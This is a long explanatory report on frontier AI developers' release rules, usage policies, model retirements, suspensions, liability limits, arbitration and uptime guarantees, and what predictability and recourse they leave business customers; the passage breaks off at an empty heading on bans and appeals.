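# Frontier AI companies' self-set release rules: predictability and recourse for business customers

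## What do frontier AI companies decide for themselves, and what does a business need from them?

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best known of this small group. These developers mostly sell access to their models rather than copies. The model runs on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer's software sends it requests over the internet and receives answers. A business customer is any organisation that uses a frontier model this way, either for its own work or inside a product it sells.

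Since the customer never receives a copy of the model, the developer still controls it after the sale. The developer can restrict the model, change the rules for using it, raise its price or withdraw it, and makes most of these decisions alone. Some of the resulting rules are contract terms, some are public promises, and some are internal rules that customers discover when they are affected by them. A business can go to court or arbitration over a contract term, but it usually has much weaker grounds for a claim based on a public promise or an internal rule.

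### The decisions and their legal standing

Before any contract is signed, the developer decides internally whether to release a model, when, to whom and with which safeguards. In spring 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it said could find and exploit security flaws unknown to the makers of the affected software. Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. It let a small number of organisations that run critical infrastructure use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems, and pledged $100 million towards that work. According to Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed*, no regulator had the authority to demand that restraint, and no government could have stopped a general release.

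Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a limited release, in which the developer makes a model available only to partners it has chosen or vetted. OpenAI does something similar for security work. Its *Changelog* for August 2026 lists two access tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, open to "approved defenders". Because the developer decides whom to approve, a business without access depends on the developer's criteria to get it.

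A usage policy is the developer's list of what customers may and may not do with its models. Anthropic publishes its policy online, and its *Commercial Terms of Service* require customers and their users to comply with it. These rules can substantially affect how a business operates. For instance, Anthropic's *Usage Policy* requires that a qualified person with authority to change the outcome review an AI recommendation to refuse an insurance claim or reject a job applicant before anyone acts on it. In the same policy, Anthropic reserves the right to update the rules as the technology and its risks evolve.

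A safety framework sets out which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. A system card accompanies a particular model and reports on its tests, risks and safeguards. Both are public statements rather than terms of sale. Anthropic lists its usage policy, data-processing addendum and price page among the documents that make up its commercial contract, but not its safety framework. This does not settle whether such a framework binds the company in some other way.

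AI companies also decide which technical safeguards to apply. The most important for customers is the safety classifier, a smaller automated system that checks requests and answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous. The company sets the classifier's rules internally. Anthropic tells customers that real-time safeguards may block certain outputs and that a block does not by itself mean the customer broke the policy, so a request that follows every written rule can still fail. Customers with a legitimate need, for example in security or the life sciences, can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme, and Anthropic decides who qualifies.

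Companies also retire older models, withdrawing them permanently and usually on an announced date. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page commits the company to at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models, "unless safety or compliance concerns require a faster timeline". Both commitments appear in documentation for programmers, so they are closer to public promises than to negotiated terms.

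Suspension and price, by contrast, are matters of contract. Suspension means that the developer cuts off some or all of a customer's access while the contract continues. Anthropic may change its published rates 30 days after posting the new ones, and the May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement allowed OpenAI to do so after 14 days. A signed agreement with OpenAI is not entirely fixed either, because the company's *Service terms*, a web page last updated on 13 November 2026, override the customer's own agreement wherever the two conflict.

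### How a decision travels down the supply chain

Many firms affected by these decisions have never dealt with a developer. Often a cloud provider offers the model on its platform, and a software vendor then builds it into the product the firm uses.

In a hypothetical case, a regional insurer with eighty staff pays a small software vendor for a program that sorts claims letters and drafts replies. The vendor runs the program on one of Anthropic's Claude models through Amazon Bedrock, the service on which Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers models from many developers. The insurer has a contract only with the vendor. Anthropic decides to retire the model, and AWS sets an end date for the model on its own platform. The vendor picks a replacement, tests it and rewrites its instructions to the model. It tells the insurer a week before the switch, although Anthropic, AWS and the vendor have known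 about the retirement for months. The new drafts are vaguer about amounts, so the claims staff go back to checking every letter by hand. The insurer can complain only to the vendor, which did not make the decision to retire the model and cannot reverse it.

On 14 April 2026, Anthropic notified developers that it would retire Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 on 15 June, 62 days later. This affected customers of Make, who use its software to build automated workflows called scenarios. Make's *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* warned them that any scenario using either model would fail after that date, and told them to replace the models in their own scenarios.

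The contracts along the chain vary more than the example suggests. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* distinguishes models that AWS itself sells, such as Alibaba's Qwen, from models that the developer sells through the platform. Claude is in the second group, so a vendor that uses it on Bedrock accepts Anthropic's commercial terms as well as Amazon's. AWS opened nearly all Bedrock models to its customers by default in October 2025, but Anthropic still requires them to submit a one-time usage form before they first use one of its models, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025).

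Further down the supply chain, vendors pass the terms on to their customers. The software company Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026), a page of a few lines, makes the models in Hyland's products subject to AWS's service terms and, where they apply, to the terms of the model's developer. Buyers have to follow the links to learn the rules. The vendor tier is large. According to SiliconANGLE's *ServiceNow partners with OpenAI to develop and deploy enterprise-grade AI agents* (2026), ServiceNow, a major supplier of business software, signed a three-year deal to build OpenAI's models into its platforms. Every customer who uses those features is in the same position as the insurer.

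A model's retirement date gets harder to track with each company between the developer and the customer. AWS gives six months' notice for most Bedrock models and 45 days for some, but for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol it follows OpenAI's schedule, including the exception for safety. DigitalOcean, a smaller cloud provider, reserves the right to adjust its notice periods to fit those of Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic advises anyone using a cloud platform to check which dates apply instead of relying on an email. In an archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, the customer acknowledges that Anthropic is not responsible for the cloud platforms and that changes to them may materially affect the customer's use of the models.

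Businesses further down this chain are more likely to inherit duties than rights. Anthropic applies its usage policy to the end users of products that contain Claude, which would include the insurer's claims staff. But the rights in its commercial terms, such as notice of termination and access to arbitration, belong to the "Customer", which in this example is the vendor. Anthropic may also suspend all of a customer's access if it reasonably believes that any one of that customer's users is breaking the rules, so the insurer could lose its program because another client of the same vendor misused it.

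### What a business needs

A business that depends on another company's decisions needs five things from that company: notice, reasons, appeal, remedy and a check by someone outside it. Notice gives the business predictability, the ability to foresee a change and prepare for it. The other four are its recourse, what it can do after a decision goes against it.

Notice has to reach the firm that must act, and leave it enough time to do so. Anthropic says it will email people when it updates its commercial terms or usage policy, but that email goes to the vendor, and the insurer sees it only if the vendor forwards it. How much notice is enough depends on the work involved. Sixty days is ample for changing a model's name in a line of code, but short for a firm that has to test a new model on thousands of old cases before it may use it.

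When an AI company cuts off a customer's access, its reasons must be specific enough that the customer can fix the problem or dispute the facts. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that Belo, a company with 60 employees who used Claude, lost its access after a message that it had broken the usage policy. The message did not identify the rule or the conduct, so Belo's chief executive, Patricio Molina, could not have corrected a violation even if there was one.

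In an appeal, a person with the power to reverse the decision reviews it afresh, soon enough for a reversal to help. Anthropic offered Belo a Google Form as its only point of contact. A form can start a real appeal if somebody reads it promptly and answers, but a company whose staff cannot work needs to know that somebody will respond, and by when.

Remedy means restored access, a refund, credits against future bills or compensation for the customer's losses. A customer may spend a few thousand dollars a year on a model and lose many times that when a product built on the model stops working, so a refund of fees can satisfy the contract but leave most of the loss uncompensated.

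An outside check is a court, regulator, auditor or other independent body that can examine a company's decision without the company's permission. A developer could offer generous notice, full explanations, a quick appeal and decent compensation, but it would still be judging its own decisions, and it could withdraw all of those things the next time it revised its terms.

### Ordinary cloud software and what is different here

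Businesses have rented computing and software on similarly one-sided terms for two decades. The AWS customer agreement, last revised in June 2026, lets AWS suspend an account immediately upon notice if it reasonably determines that the customer's use poses a security risk. AWS may also end the contract for any reason or raise prices on 30 days' notice. The agreement caps either side's liability at roughly what the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Anthropic's terms are close to these on termination, price and liability. They are more generous on changes to the contract itself, since Anthropic's amendments normally take effect after 30 days and AWS's can apply as soon as they are posted.

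AI developers differ from large software suppliers in how much notice they give before retiring a product. AWS promises at least 12 months' notice before it discontinues a material function that a customer is using, with exceptions for emergencies, intellectual-property claims and legal duties. Microsoft's *Modern Lifecycle Policy* also provides 12 months' notice before support ends for a product that has no successor. The comparison with Microsoft is imperfect, because AI developers nearly always offer a successor. Still, the 60 days or six months that AI developers give leaves customers less time to plan than a year would, and new model generations arrive quickly.

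A more fundamental difference is the reason for a withdrawal. A cloud company normally cuts a customer off because of something the customer did, a fault in the system or a legal order. A frontier model can be withdrawn even when it works exactly as designed, because the developer or someone else concludes that what it can do is too dangerous. Every customer can then lose the product overnight through no fault of their own. Customers lost Claude Fable 5 for 19 days in 2026.

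Replacing the product is also harder. Few companies train models at the frontier, and they reserve similar powers, so a second supplier protects a business better against one company's decision than against contract terms common across the industry. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are the main alternative, since their developer cannot switch off existing copies. Just Security raises the same property as a concern, because nobody can withdraw a model once its developer has released the weights.

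A replacement model can also be better on average but worse at the one task a customer cares about. Customers can't check it against a complete specification, as they could a new version of a database, because nobody can write one for how a language model will answer. OpenAI advises customers to run representative requests through the old and new models and compare outputs, speed and cost before they switch. This is sensible, but it leaves the work and the expense with the customer. Some of the old controls are disappearing as well. Anthropic has removed the "temperature" setting, which programmers used to adjust how much a model's answers varied, from the version of its interface dated 21 October 2026.

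### The case for company discretion

There are good arguments for leaving these decisions with the developers. They train the models, run the tests and see the attempted misuse, so they usually know about a danger before anyone else. They may also have to act within hours. If a model is giving real help to people attacking hospitals, six months' notice of its withdrawal means six more months of attacks, and publishing exactly what the classifier blocks would show attackers how to get round it. Fixed rules could also make companies slower to pull a dangerous model because they must first give customers notice. Mythos Preview is a fair example of discretion used well. Even Just Security, which wants binding regulation, called Anthropic's choices there apparently reasonable.

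It objects that the next company might choose differently, and it would give regulators the power to test a model before general release and to hold it back. That would protect the public from a reckless launch but do little for the insurer, whose problems start when a model it already uses changes or disappears.

The need for speed is a strong reason to act without notice in an emergency, but it doesn't justify refusing to give reasons a few days later, hear an appeal or compensate a customer cut off by mistake. Most of the decisions described above, from price changes to routine retirements, are not emergencies.

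## What can a business claim under its contract with an AI company?

If an AI company cuts off a business by mistake, the business can recover very little under the standard contracts. Anthropic and OpenAI both exclude liability for the kinds of loss that an interruption usually causes, and Anthropic accepts no liability for a suspension. OpenAI's terms are better for customers on several points, but they have only a few days to use one of the most important rights.

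OpenAI has revised its Services Agreement since May 2025. The current text took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to OpenAI's programming interface (API) and its ChatGPT plans for businesses, according to ConductAtlas (2026), an independent archive of companies' terms. The current clauses on reduced functionality, refunds and indirect losses, as quoted in ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms*, have the same wording as the May 2025 version.

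### Suspension and termination

Anthropic may suspend access for misuse by the customer or one of its users, but also for reasons unrelated to the customer's conduct. These reasons include an attack on Anthropic's services, a law that prohibits it from serving the customer, a material increase in the cost of serving the customer, and a decision by one of its vendors to cut Anthropic off. Anthropic needs only a reasonable belief that a ground for suspension exists, except when that ground is a vendor's decision.

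If Anthropic suspends a customer's access, it promises "reasonable efforts" to notify the customer in writing, and to restore access as soon as reasonably possible once the cause is resolved. It doesn't promise advance notice, an explanation or a limit on how long the suspension lasts. It accepts no liability for the consequences, including lost data and lost profits.

If Anthropic ends the contract because of a breach, it must describe the breach and give the customer 30 days to fix it. But Anthropic can avoid both duties by terminating "for convenience", meaning without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice.

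A customer that, like Belo, was suspended without learning which rule it had broken may still be able to argue that Anthropic breached the contract. Anthropic's waiver of liability applies to a "Service Suspension", which the contract defines as a suspension on one of the listed grounds. If Anthropic had no reasonable basis for believing that one of those grounds applied, the customer could argue that the waiver doesn't cover the suspension. An arbitrator might accept this, but the general limits on damages would still apply.

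OpenAI had narrower powers under the May 2025 version. It could suspend a customer if the law required it, if the customer violated the agreement or OpenAI's policies, or if it needed to deal with a "Security Emergency". The definition of an emergency was broad and included any use that could reasonably expose OpenAI to legal liability, but OpenAI agreed to make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first, to keep an emergency suspension as narrow as the danger allowed, and to help restore access afterwards.

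If one end user caused the problem, OpenAI could ask the customer to suspend that person's account. This would help the regional insurer in the earlier example, because its vendor could remove the client that misused the model and keep the service running for everyone else. But OpenAI did not have to try this before suspending the customer's entire account.

The May 2025 version also gave OpenAI no right to terminate for convenience. Either side could end the agreement over insolvency or a material breach that the other failed to fix. Otherwise, the service ran for the term on the order form, which sets the price, quantity and length of the purchase. A business with a one-year order therefore had a stronger claim to a year of service from OpenAI than Anthropic's published terms would give it.

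### What the developer promises to supply

Anthropic supplies its services "as is" and "as available". It doesn't promise that they will be accurate, uninterrupted or fit for the customer's purpose. Its only warranties are that it has the authority to sign the contract and that signing doesn't break its own corporate rules.

Anthropic also does not promise in these terms to supply any particular model. Its commitment to give 60 days' notice before retiring a model is on a documentation page rather than in the contract, and the contract supersedes all other understandings between the parties about the service. A customer that got only 20 days' notice would therefore find it hard to show a breach of contract.

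In the May 2025 version of its contract, OpenAI warranted that its services would conform "in all material respects" with its documentation, including its public documentation. If the documentation says a model can read images and the model stops reading them, the customer has a claim. OpenAI also promises in its public documentation to give six months' notice before retiring a model, so a customer could argue that the warranty covers this promise, subject to the exception for safety and compliance.

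The warranty is weaker than it looks because OpenAI writes the documentation and can change it. The documentation also contains little about how well a model performs a particular job. The insurer whose new drafts were vaguer about amounts probably couldn't show that the replacement model fell short of the documentation.

OpenAI must email the customer if an update materially reduces what the service can do. The customer then has five business days to decide whether to end the contract, which requires 30 days' written notice. Few firms could test a change on their own cases in that time. ConductAtlas quotes the same termination right from the current agreement.

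Leaving could also be expensive for a customer that has promised to spend a minimum amount. Under the May 2025 version, any unpaid part of that commitment fell due immediately when the agreement ended, unless the customer had terminated "for cause". OpenAI did not say whether leaving over reduced functionality counted as cause. A customer that left because the service got worse, with $600,000 of its commitment unpaid, could face a demand for all of it. The customer would have a reasonable defence, since OpenAI had expressly given it the right to leave, but might have to go to arbitration to use that defence.

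Anthropic and OpenAI can both change their standard terms during a contract. Anthropic gives 30 days' notice of amendments, except those that respond to a change in the law, and no amendment is retroactive. As of May 2025, OpenAI gave 30 days' notice of changes it judged material and no notice of other changes. Its updates did not apply to an order form both sides had already signed, unless the law required the update or the customer started using a newly launched service. The order form also took priority over OpenAI's service terms, which override the rest of the agreement.

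### Limits on damages

A customer that proves a breach still has to show that the contract allows it to recover its losses. Lawyers distinguish direct losses, which follow naturally from the breach, from indirect or consequential losses, which depend on the customer's own circumstances. If a shop pays for a delivery van that never arrives, the extra cost of hiring another van is usually a direct loss, and the profit the shop loses on missed sales is usually an indirect one.

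Anthropic excludes liability for indirect losses, in which it includes lost profits, revenue, contracts and data, and the cost of buying substitute services. It caps liability for other losses at the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. These limits apply even if Anthropic was negligent and knew the loss was likely. The only exception in the terms is for indemnities.

OpenAI used a similar structure in May 2025, with the same 12-month cap, but named only lost profits as an example of an indirect loss. Neither the exclusion nor the cap applied in cases of gross negligence or wilful misconduct. ConductAtlas' *Exceptions to aggregate liability cap* (2026) quotes the same exceptions to the cap from the current agreement. These exceptions are unlikely to help after a normal outage, because gross negligence is much more serious than ordinary carelessness. They might help a customer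 that OpenAI cut off while knowing it had no grounds to.

These limits formally protect both sides, but they matter more to the customer, whose revenue depends on the service, and most of all to vendors. A vendor that has promised its own clients compensation for downtime must pay them, and will have great difficulty recovering that money from the developer.

Courts do not enforce every limit of this kind. Both companies apply theirs only as far as the law permits. Irish law governs both contracts for customers in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK, and Californian law governs them for everyone else. A court would generally not let a company use a contract to escape liability for its own fraud. But courts are usually more willing to uphold a limit between two businesses than one a company imposes on consumers. Limits on liability are also very common. ConductAtlas found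 similar provisions on 281 of the 343 platforms it tracks.

### Indemnities

An indemnity is a promise to protect another party against a claim by an outsider. Anthropic indemnifies its customers only against intellectual property claims. If a publisher sues a paying customer because Claude's output, or the data Anthropic used to train Claude, infringes its copyright, Anthropic defends the case and pays the judgment. The 12-month cap does not apply. Anthropic excludes claims that arise from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from combining the output with other technology. It also excludes trademark claims over output that the customer uses in trade.

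OpenAI indemnifies customers of its API and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare against claims that outputs infringe. Its exceptions are similar, but a customer also loses the protection if it disabled or ignored a relevant citation, filtering or safety feature. The indemnity doesn't cover preview or beta services. Under the May 2025 version of the contract, OpenAI could not materially reduce the indemnity for outputs without the customer's written agreement, which made it one of the few promises OpenAI could not change alone.

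Neither company's indemnity covers ordinary mistakes. If the insurer's program wrongly tells a policyholder that her policy covers a flood, and she sues, the insurer and its vendor have to deal with the claim themselves.

In return, the customer indemnifies the developer. Anthropic's customers must cover outsiders' claims relating to their inputs, or to any use of the service that breaks the usage policy, including use by their own users. This indemnity is also uncapped. One client's misuse could therefore leave a small vendor owing Anthropic an unlimited amount, even though the vendor could recover at most a year's fees if Anthropic failed to supply the service.

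### Arbitration

Customers generally cannot take a claim for damages to court. They must first try to settle it informally, for 45 days with Anthropic or 60 days under OpenAI's May 2025 terms. If that fails, a single arbitrator, in effect a private judge, makes a binding decision. Anthropic's arbitrations take place in San Francisco, or in Dublin for customers in the EEA, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI allowed hearings by telephone or video and exempted claims small enough for a small claims court. The party that started an arbitration paid the filing fees.

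In arbitration, someone independent of the developer can decide, for example, whether Anthropic's belief that a customer broke the rules was reasonable. But arbitration is too slow to restore a service that a business needs now. A customer that lost a model for 19 days would have it back before the informal stage ended.

For a faster remedy, the customer would need a court order. Anthropic lets either side seek equitable relief (an order to do something or to stop doing it), so a suspended customer could ask a court to restore its access. The request might well fail, since Anthropic can end the contract on 30 days' notice anyway. In the May 2025 version, OpenAI made a much narrower exception, for orders to stop unauthorised use or abuse of its services or infringement of intellectual property, which OpenAI is more likely to want than its customers are.

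Both companies also rule out class actions. This matters when a withdrawal affects thousands of customers, because many will have lost too little to justify their own arbitration. OpenAI's May 2025 version reduced the problem a little. If at least 25 customers with the same lawyers filed similar claims within 90 days, the arbitration provider would group them into batches of up to 50, with one arbitrator and one set of fees for each batch.

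Firms that buy through a vendor can't use even these procedures, and OpenAI expressly denied third parties any rights under its May 2025 agreement.

### Uptime guarantees

A service level agreement (SLA) is a contractual promise of availability, usually backed by credits against future bills. A claim under an SLA avoids many of the problems above, because the customer only has to show that the service was down for long enough. But not every customer has an SLA, and the definition of downtime is often narrow.

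Anthropic's *Service tiers* offers ordinary API customers "best-effort availability", which is not a guarantee. Only organisations that already have a capacity commitment can use a higher-priority tier. According to Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026), Anthropic reported that its API was available about 99.05% of the time over the 90 days to late April 2026, with roughly 20 hours of disruption. Uptime Institute, which researches data centre reliability, considers this substandard for business software.

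OpenAI's *Scale Tier for API Customers* promises large customers 99.9% uptime, which allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. Customers buy capacity in advance, for at least 30 days, on one specific version of a model. A unit of capacity for GPT-5.5 costs $750 a day, so the smallest purchase is $22,500. Because the purchase is tied to one model, normal service on other models should not hide an outage on that one. The guarantee's value depends on what OpenAI pays when it misses the target.

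Cloud providers offer SLAs more widely. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Service Level Agreement* (2023) applies to every account that uses Bedrock. AWS gives a credit if monthly uptime in a region falls below 99.9%:

| Monthly uptime | Credit, as a share of that month's Bedrock charges in the region |
|---|---|
| 99.0% to just under 99.9% | 10% |
| 95.0% to just under 99.0% | 25% |
| Below 95.0% | 100% |

If a Bedrock customer had a month at the 99.05% that Anthropic reported, it would get 10% off a future bill.

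AWS calculates monthly uptime by averaging the share of a customer's requests that succeed in each five-minute interval. It counts a request as failed only if the request returns a "500" error, the standard code for a server fault. It treats any interval without requests as 100% available, so a customer that stops sending requests to a broken service reduces its credit.

AWS gives no credit for downtime caused by factors outside its control, by its suspension of the customer, or by underlying software that makes a model inoperable. For other downtime, the customer must claim the credit by the end of the second billing cycle after the incident and include error logs and figures for each affected interval. The credit is the customer's only remedy for the outage unless its agreement says otherwise.

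Customers can easily mistake an uptime target for a guarantee. In November 2025, AWS began selling reserved capacity for Claude Sonnet 4.5 for one or three months at a time. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock introduces Reserved Service tier* (2025) says this tier "targets 99.5% uptime", but that wording alone does not commit AWS to pay anything if uptime is lower.

Google Cloud's *Gemini Online Inference API on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform Service Level Agreement* defines downtime as an error rate above 5%. If 4% of a customer's requests failed throughout the month, Google would record no downtime, while AWS would record 96% uptime and owe a 25% credit. Google's credits are also the customer's only remedy for a missed target. If a business buys through a reseller, the credit applies to the reseller's order, so the business benefits only if the reseller passes it on.

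### A worked example

Suppose a firm pays $100,000 a month for AI models and loses access to one of them for 19 days, the length of the Claude Fable 5 withdrawal in 2026. The firm's main product depends on that model, so the firm loses $3 million in revenue. It also spends $400,000 on switching, with $250,000 going to a substitute from another supplier and $150,000 to its engineers' time to adapt and test the product.

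The firm has lost $3.4 million and can claim very little of it. The contract caps damages at twelve months of fees, which come to $1.2 million, so the firm will bear at least $2.2 million of the loss. The cap does not entitle the firm to $1.2 million, because it only limits damages that the firm can otherwise claim.

If the firm buys directly from Anthropic, the firm first has to show a breach of contract. If Anthropic suspended access on one of its listed grounds, Anthropic owes nothing for the consequences. If Anthropic withdrew the model for another reason, the firm has to identify a promise that Anthropic broke, but Anthropic never promised to supply that model or to avoid interruptions.

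The firm would have a better chance of proving a breach under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's contract, because it could argue that the service no longer matched its documentation. OpenAI could answer that the law required the suspension. It could also rely on its force majeure clause, which excuses failures due to events beyond its control and lists government action as an example.

If the firm did prove a breach, its position on each loss would be roughly as follows:

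| Loss | Amount | Anthropic | OpenAI (May 2025 version) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $3,000,000 | Excluded; the terms list lost revenue | Almost certainly excluded as an indirect loss |
| Substitute model | $250,000 | Probably excluded; the terms list substitute services | Arguably a direct loss |
| Engineers' time | $150,000 | Arguably a direct loss | Arguably a direct loss |
| Most the firm could expect | | $150,000 | $400,000 |

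The firm could argue that Anthropic's contract excludes the cost of a substitute only where it is an indirect loss, which would raise the most it could recover from Anthropic to $400,000 as well. That is a third of the $1.2 million cap, so the cap would limit the firm's claim only if it could also claim lost revenue. Under OpenAI's contract, it could do that by proving gross negligence or wilful misconduct, but then the cap would no longer apply.

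An SLA might not help much. Suppose the firm buys all its models through Bedrock in one region, it sends 60% of its requests to the lost model throughout the month, and the 19 days fall within one 30-day billing cycle. AWS measures availability only for models that are available on Bedrock. Once the model is withdrawn, requests to it should no longer count, and they would normally return a different error code anyway. The firm's other models are working, so its uptime is 100% and it gets no credit.

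The result would be different if the model stayed on Bedrock but every request to it returned a 500 error. Uptime would be 40% for 19 days and 100% for the other 11, which averages 62%. The firm would get a credit for the full $100,000, unless AWS could show that faulty underlying software had made the model inoperable. If the firm stopped sending requests to the model after one day, its uptime for the month would be 98% and its credit $25,000.

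The largest of these credits would cover only about 3% of the loss, and the firm could use it only against future Bedrock bills. Buying through AWS wouldn't give the firm a better claim for the rest of the loss, because Anthropic's terms would still apply to Claude and AWS would owe nothing for the outage beyond the credit.

### Better terms for large buyers

Large customers can negotiate terms. Redress Compliance's *The SLA Gap in Enterprise AI Contracts* describes a global financial services firm that used AI to process documents and had no SLA. After a four-hour outage disrupted the firm's work for clients, Redress negotiated an SLA for it. Redress is a consultancy with an interest in publicising such cases, but this one suggests that a supplier will sometimes add a guarantee it does not offer as standard.

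Most negotiated contracts are confidential, so other customers can't learn from them what to ask for. ServiceNow and OpenAI, for example, did not disclose the terms of their three-year deal. SiliconANGLE, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that ServiceNow had made a revenue commitment to OpenAI, but any protection ServiceNow has if OpenAI withdraws a model is not public.

The General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, approved its own version of OpenAI's agreement on 30 April 2026, and the contract is public. If OpenAI discontinues a service that an agency has contracted for, the agency gets a pro rata refund of unused prepaid fees. An agency that paid for a year in advance and lost the service after nine months would get a quarter of its money back. It is less clear whether the refund would apply if OpenAI withdrew one model but kept the rest of the service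 running.

Ordinary customers do not appear to get this refund. The May 2025 version for businesses has no such clause, although OpenAI promised to refund prepaid fees if it ended the agreement because of an intellectual property claim. As ConductAtlas quotes it, the current version keeps fees non-refundable unless the law or another part of the agreement provides otherwise.

Federal agencies also have better protection against suspension. OpenAI may suspend their access only if the law requires it or to deal with a security emergency, and only for as long as reasonably necessary. A breach of OpenAI's policies is not enough on its own. Agencies do not indemnify OpenAI, and their disputes follow the procedure for government contracts rather than private arbitration. OpenAI must keep performing the contract during a dispute. That duty would be worth more than a refund to a business whose product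 has stopped working, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI offers it in the standard terms.

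## How much notice do businesses get when usage rules or models change?

Businesses have had about a month to adapt to each recent revision of Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies. The two companies usually give two to six months' notice before retiring a model from the API. Other changes have come with a few days' warning or none, and some of these were mistakes that the developer took weeks to find.

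### New usage rules

Anthropic revises its usage policy about once a year. Its *Usage policy update* (2025) appeared on 15 August 2025, 31 days before the new rules took effect. Its *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) appeared on 8 October and gave customers 35 days' notice. The current version of OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) dates from 21 October and took effect 30 days later. A printout from 3 October 2025 shows the previous revision, *Usage policies* (2025), with an effective date of 29 October, so customers had at least 26 days' notice.

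Anthropic emails its customers about revisions to its usage policy. OpenAI has a form for people who want to follow changes to its policy, so a business that hasn't filled it in may need to check the policy from time to time.

Anthropic describes most of its 2026 changes as clarifications of existing rules, but they still matter to customers. In *Claudes neue Usage Policy*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that once a rule is explicit, a client or the in-house legal department can hold a product team to it.

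Clarifying a rule can change which businesses it covers, as happened with Anthropic's rules for high-risk uses. In 2025 Anthropic said that its requirements for human review and disclosure of AI use were for output that reaches consumers, "and not for business to business interactions". A company that sold employers software for ranking job applicants could reasonably have concluded that it was exempt. Anthropic's November 2026 policy applies the requirements to anyone who uses Claude to make a high-risk recommendation in one of eleven areas, including ranking candidates. A qualified person now has to review the ranking before the employer acts on it, and somebody has to tell the candidates that AI helped produce it.

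The regional insurer from the earlier example would be less affected. Anthropic exempts internal drafting, so claims staff who decide each claim themselves can keep using the program to draft their letters. Where the law permits, the insurer could also let the program pay a claim in full without prior review. It could not let the program offer a reduced payment without review, because Anthropic does not treat a partial approval as wholly favourable to the policyholder.

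Thirty-five days is very little time for a company that uses Claude to control machines, though it is plenty for one that only has to add a sentence about AI to a letter. Under the new rules for physical actions, equipment that could injure people must stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection to Anthropic's services, and a controller independent of the model must enforce limits on speed or force. A manufacturer that had relied on the model to limit its delivery robots' speed would have to redesign, test and perhaps recertify them.

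Anthropic has also relaxed some rules. In 2025 it lifted its broad ban on lobbying and campaign content but kept a ban on targeting voters. *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the 2026 revision also ended the blanket ban on personalised vote targeting and took journalism off the high-risk list. A campaign consultancy that chose another supplier in 2025 because of the targeting ban could not have known that the ban would last only 14 more months. The same revision expressly prohibits networks of supposedly independent websites built to influence search engines and AI answers, which will affect some marketing agencies.

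OpenAI's changes look smaller but may affect more products. The 2025 text prohibited automating high-stakes "decisions" in sensitive areas without human review. The 2026 text replaces "decisions" with "actions", and includes transactions and submissions. The old wording might not have covered a software agent that files mortgage applications without anyone checking them, since the bank makes the decision, but the new wording clearly does.

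Switching suppliers would not always avoid such a rule. The law firm Baker Donelson found in *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies* that OpenAI's 2025 rule on professional advice mirrored changes Anthropic had announced that August. Both companies wanted a human professional involved in fields such as law and health care.

Since November 2026, OpenAI has also required prior approval for any platform that gives third parties direct access to its models, such as a service that sells access to several developers' models through one connection. Products that only use a model for their own features don't need approval. OpenAI sets no deadline for answering applications, so a company could have applied on the day the rule was announced and still been waiting when it took effect.

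Customers with negotiated contracts have some protection. OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) confirms that express permissions in existing agreements continue to apply. If a business's product depends on an unusual use, written permission protects it better than a month's notice.

OpenAI's service terms change more often than its usage policy. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Service Terms* (2026) lists changes in early June, mid-June, early September, late September and October, and OpenAI revised the terms again in November. Most of these revisions add terms for a new product without changing those for existing uses. But one revision covers OpenAI's personal agents, called Dots, and makes the customer responsible for whatever the agents do and buy on its behalf. A firm whose staff had started using the agents could easily miss this change if it reviewed its contracts only once a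 year.

### Rules about who the customer is

A customer can follow every usage rule and still lose access because of its location or ownership. Anthropic sells only in countries on its list of supported regions. In September 2025 it extended this restriction to companies operating anywhere that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported regions such as China. A software firm in Singapore could therefore become ineligible if its founders sold 51% of its shares to a company based in Shenzhen.

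Anthropic prohibits customers from giving others, including end users, access that breaches its regional policy. A vendor may therefore need to check who owns the businesses it sells to, which small software companies rarely do.

Anthropic has also reduced a customer's access because of who was expected to buy the company. In June 2025 it withdrew most of the direct Claude capacity it supplied to Windsurf, a maker of coding tools that OpenAI was reportedly about to acquire. Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, said the company had less than five days' notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI. The commercial reason was understandable but unrelated to misuse, and Windsurf's own customers lost part of their service because of a sale that fell through the following month.

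Anthropic also restricts the software that customers use to reach Claude. Some outside coding tools used a customer's flat-price Claude subscription by posing as Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding tool. According to AI Hackers' *Anthropic ToS changes 2025*, Anthropic started blocking these tools on 9 January 2026, which broke many of them. On 18 February, according to The AI Report's *Anthropic Clarifies Terms for Third-Party AI Agents, Impacting OpenClaw Users*, it clarified its consumer terms on connecting through outside agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out tasks for its user. The November 2026 usage policy explicitly forbids services that route requests through consumer subscriptions.

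The block came 40 days before the clarification. Anthropic could fairly reply that the maker of a tool that disguises itself as another program should expect such a block. That reply is weaker for a small business that had bought the subscriptions and picked the tool without knowing how it connected.

### Bans and appeals

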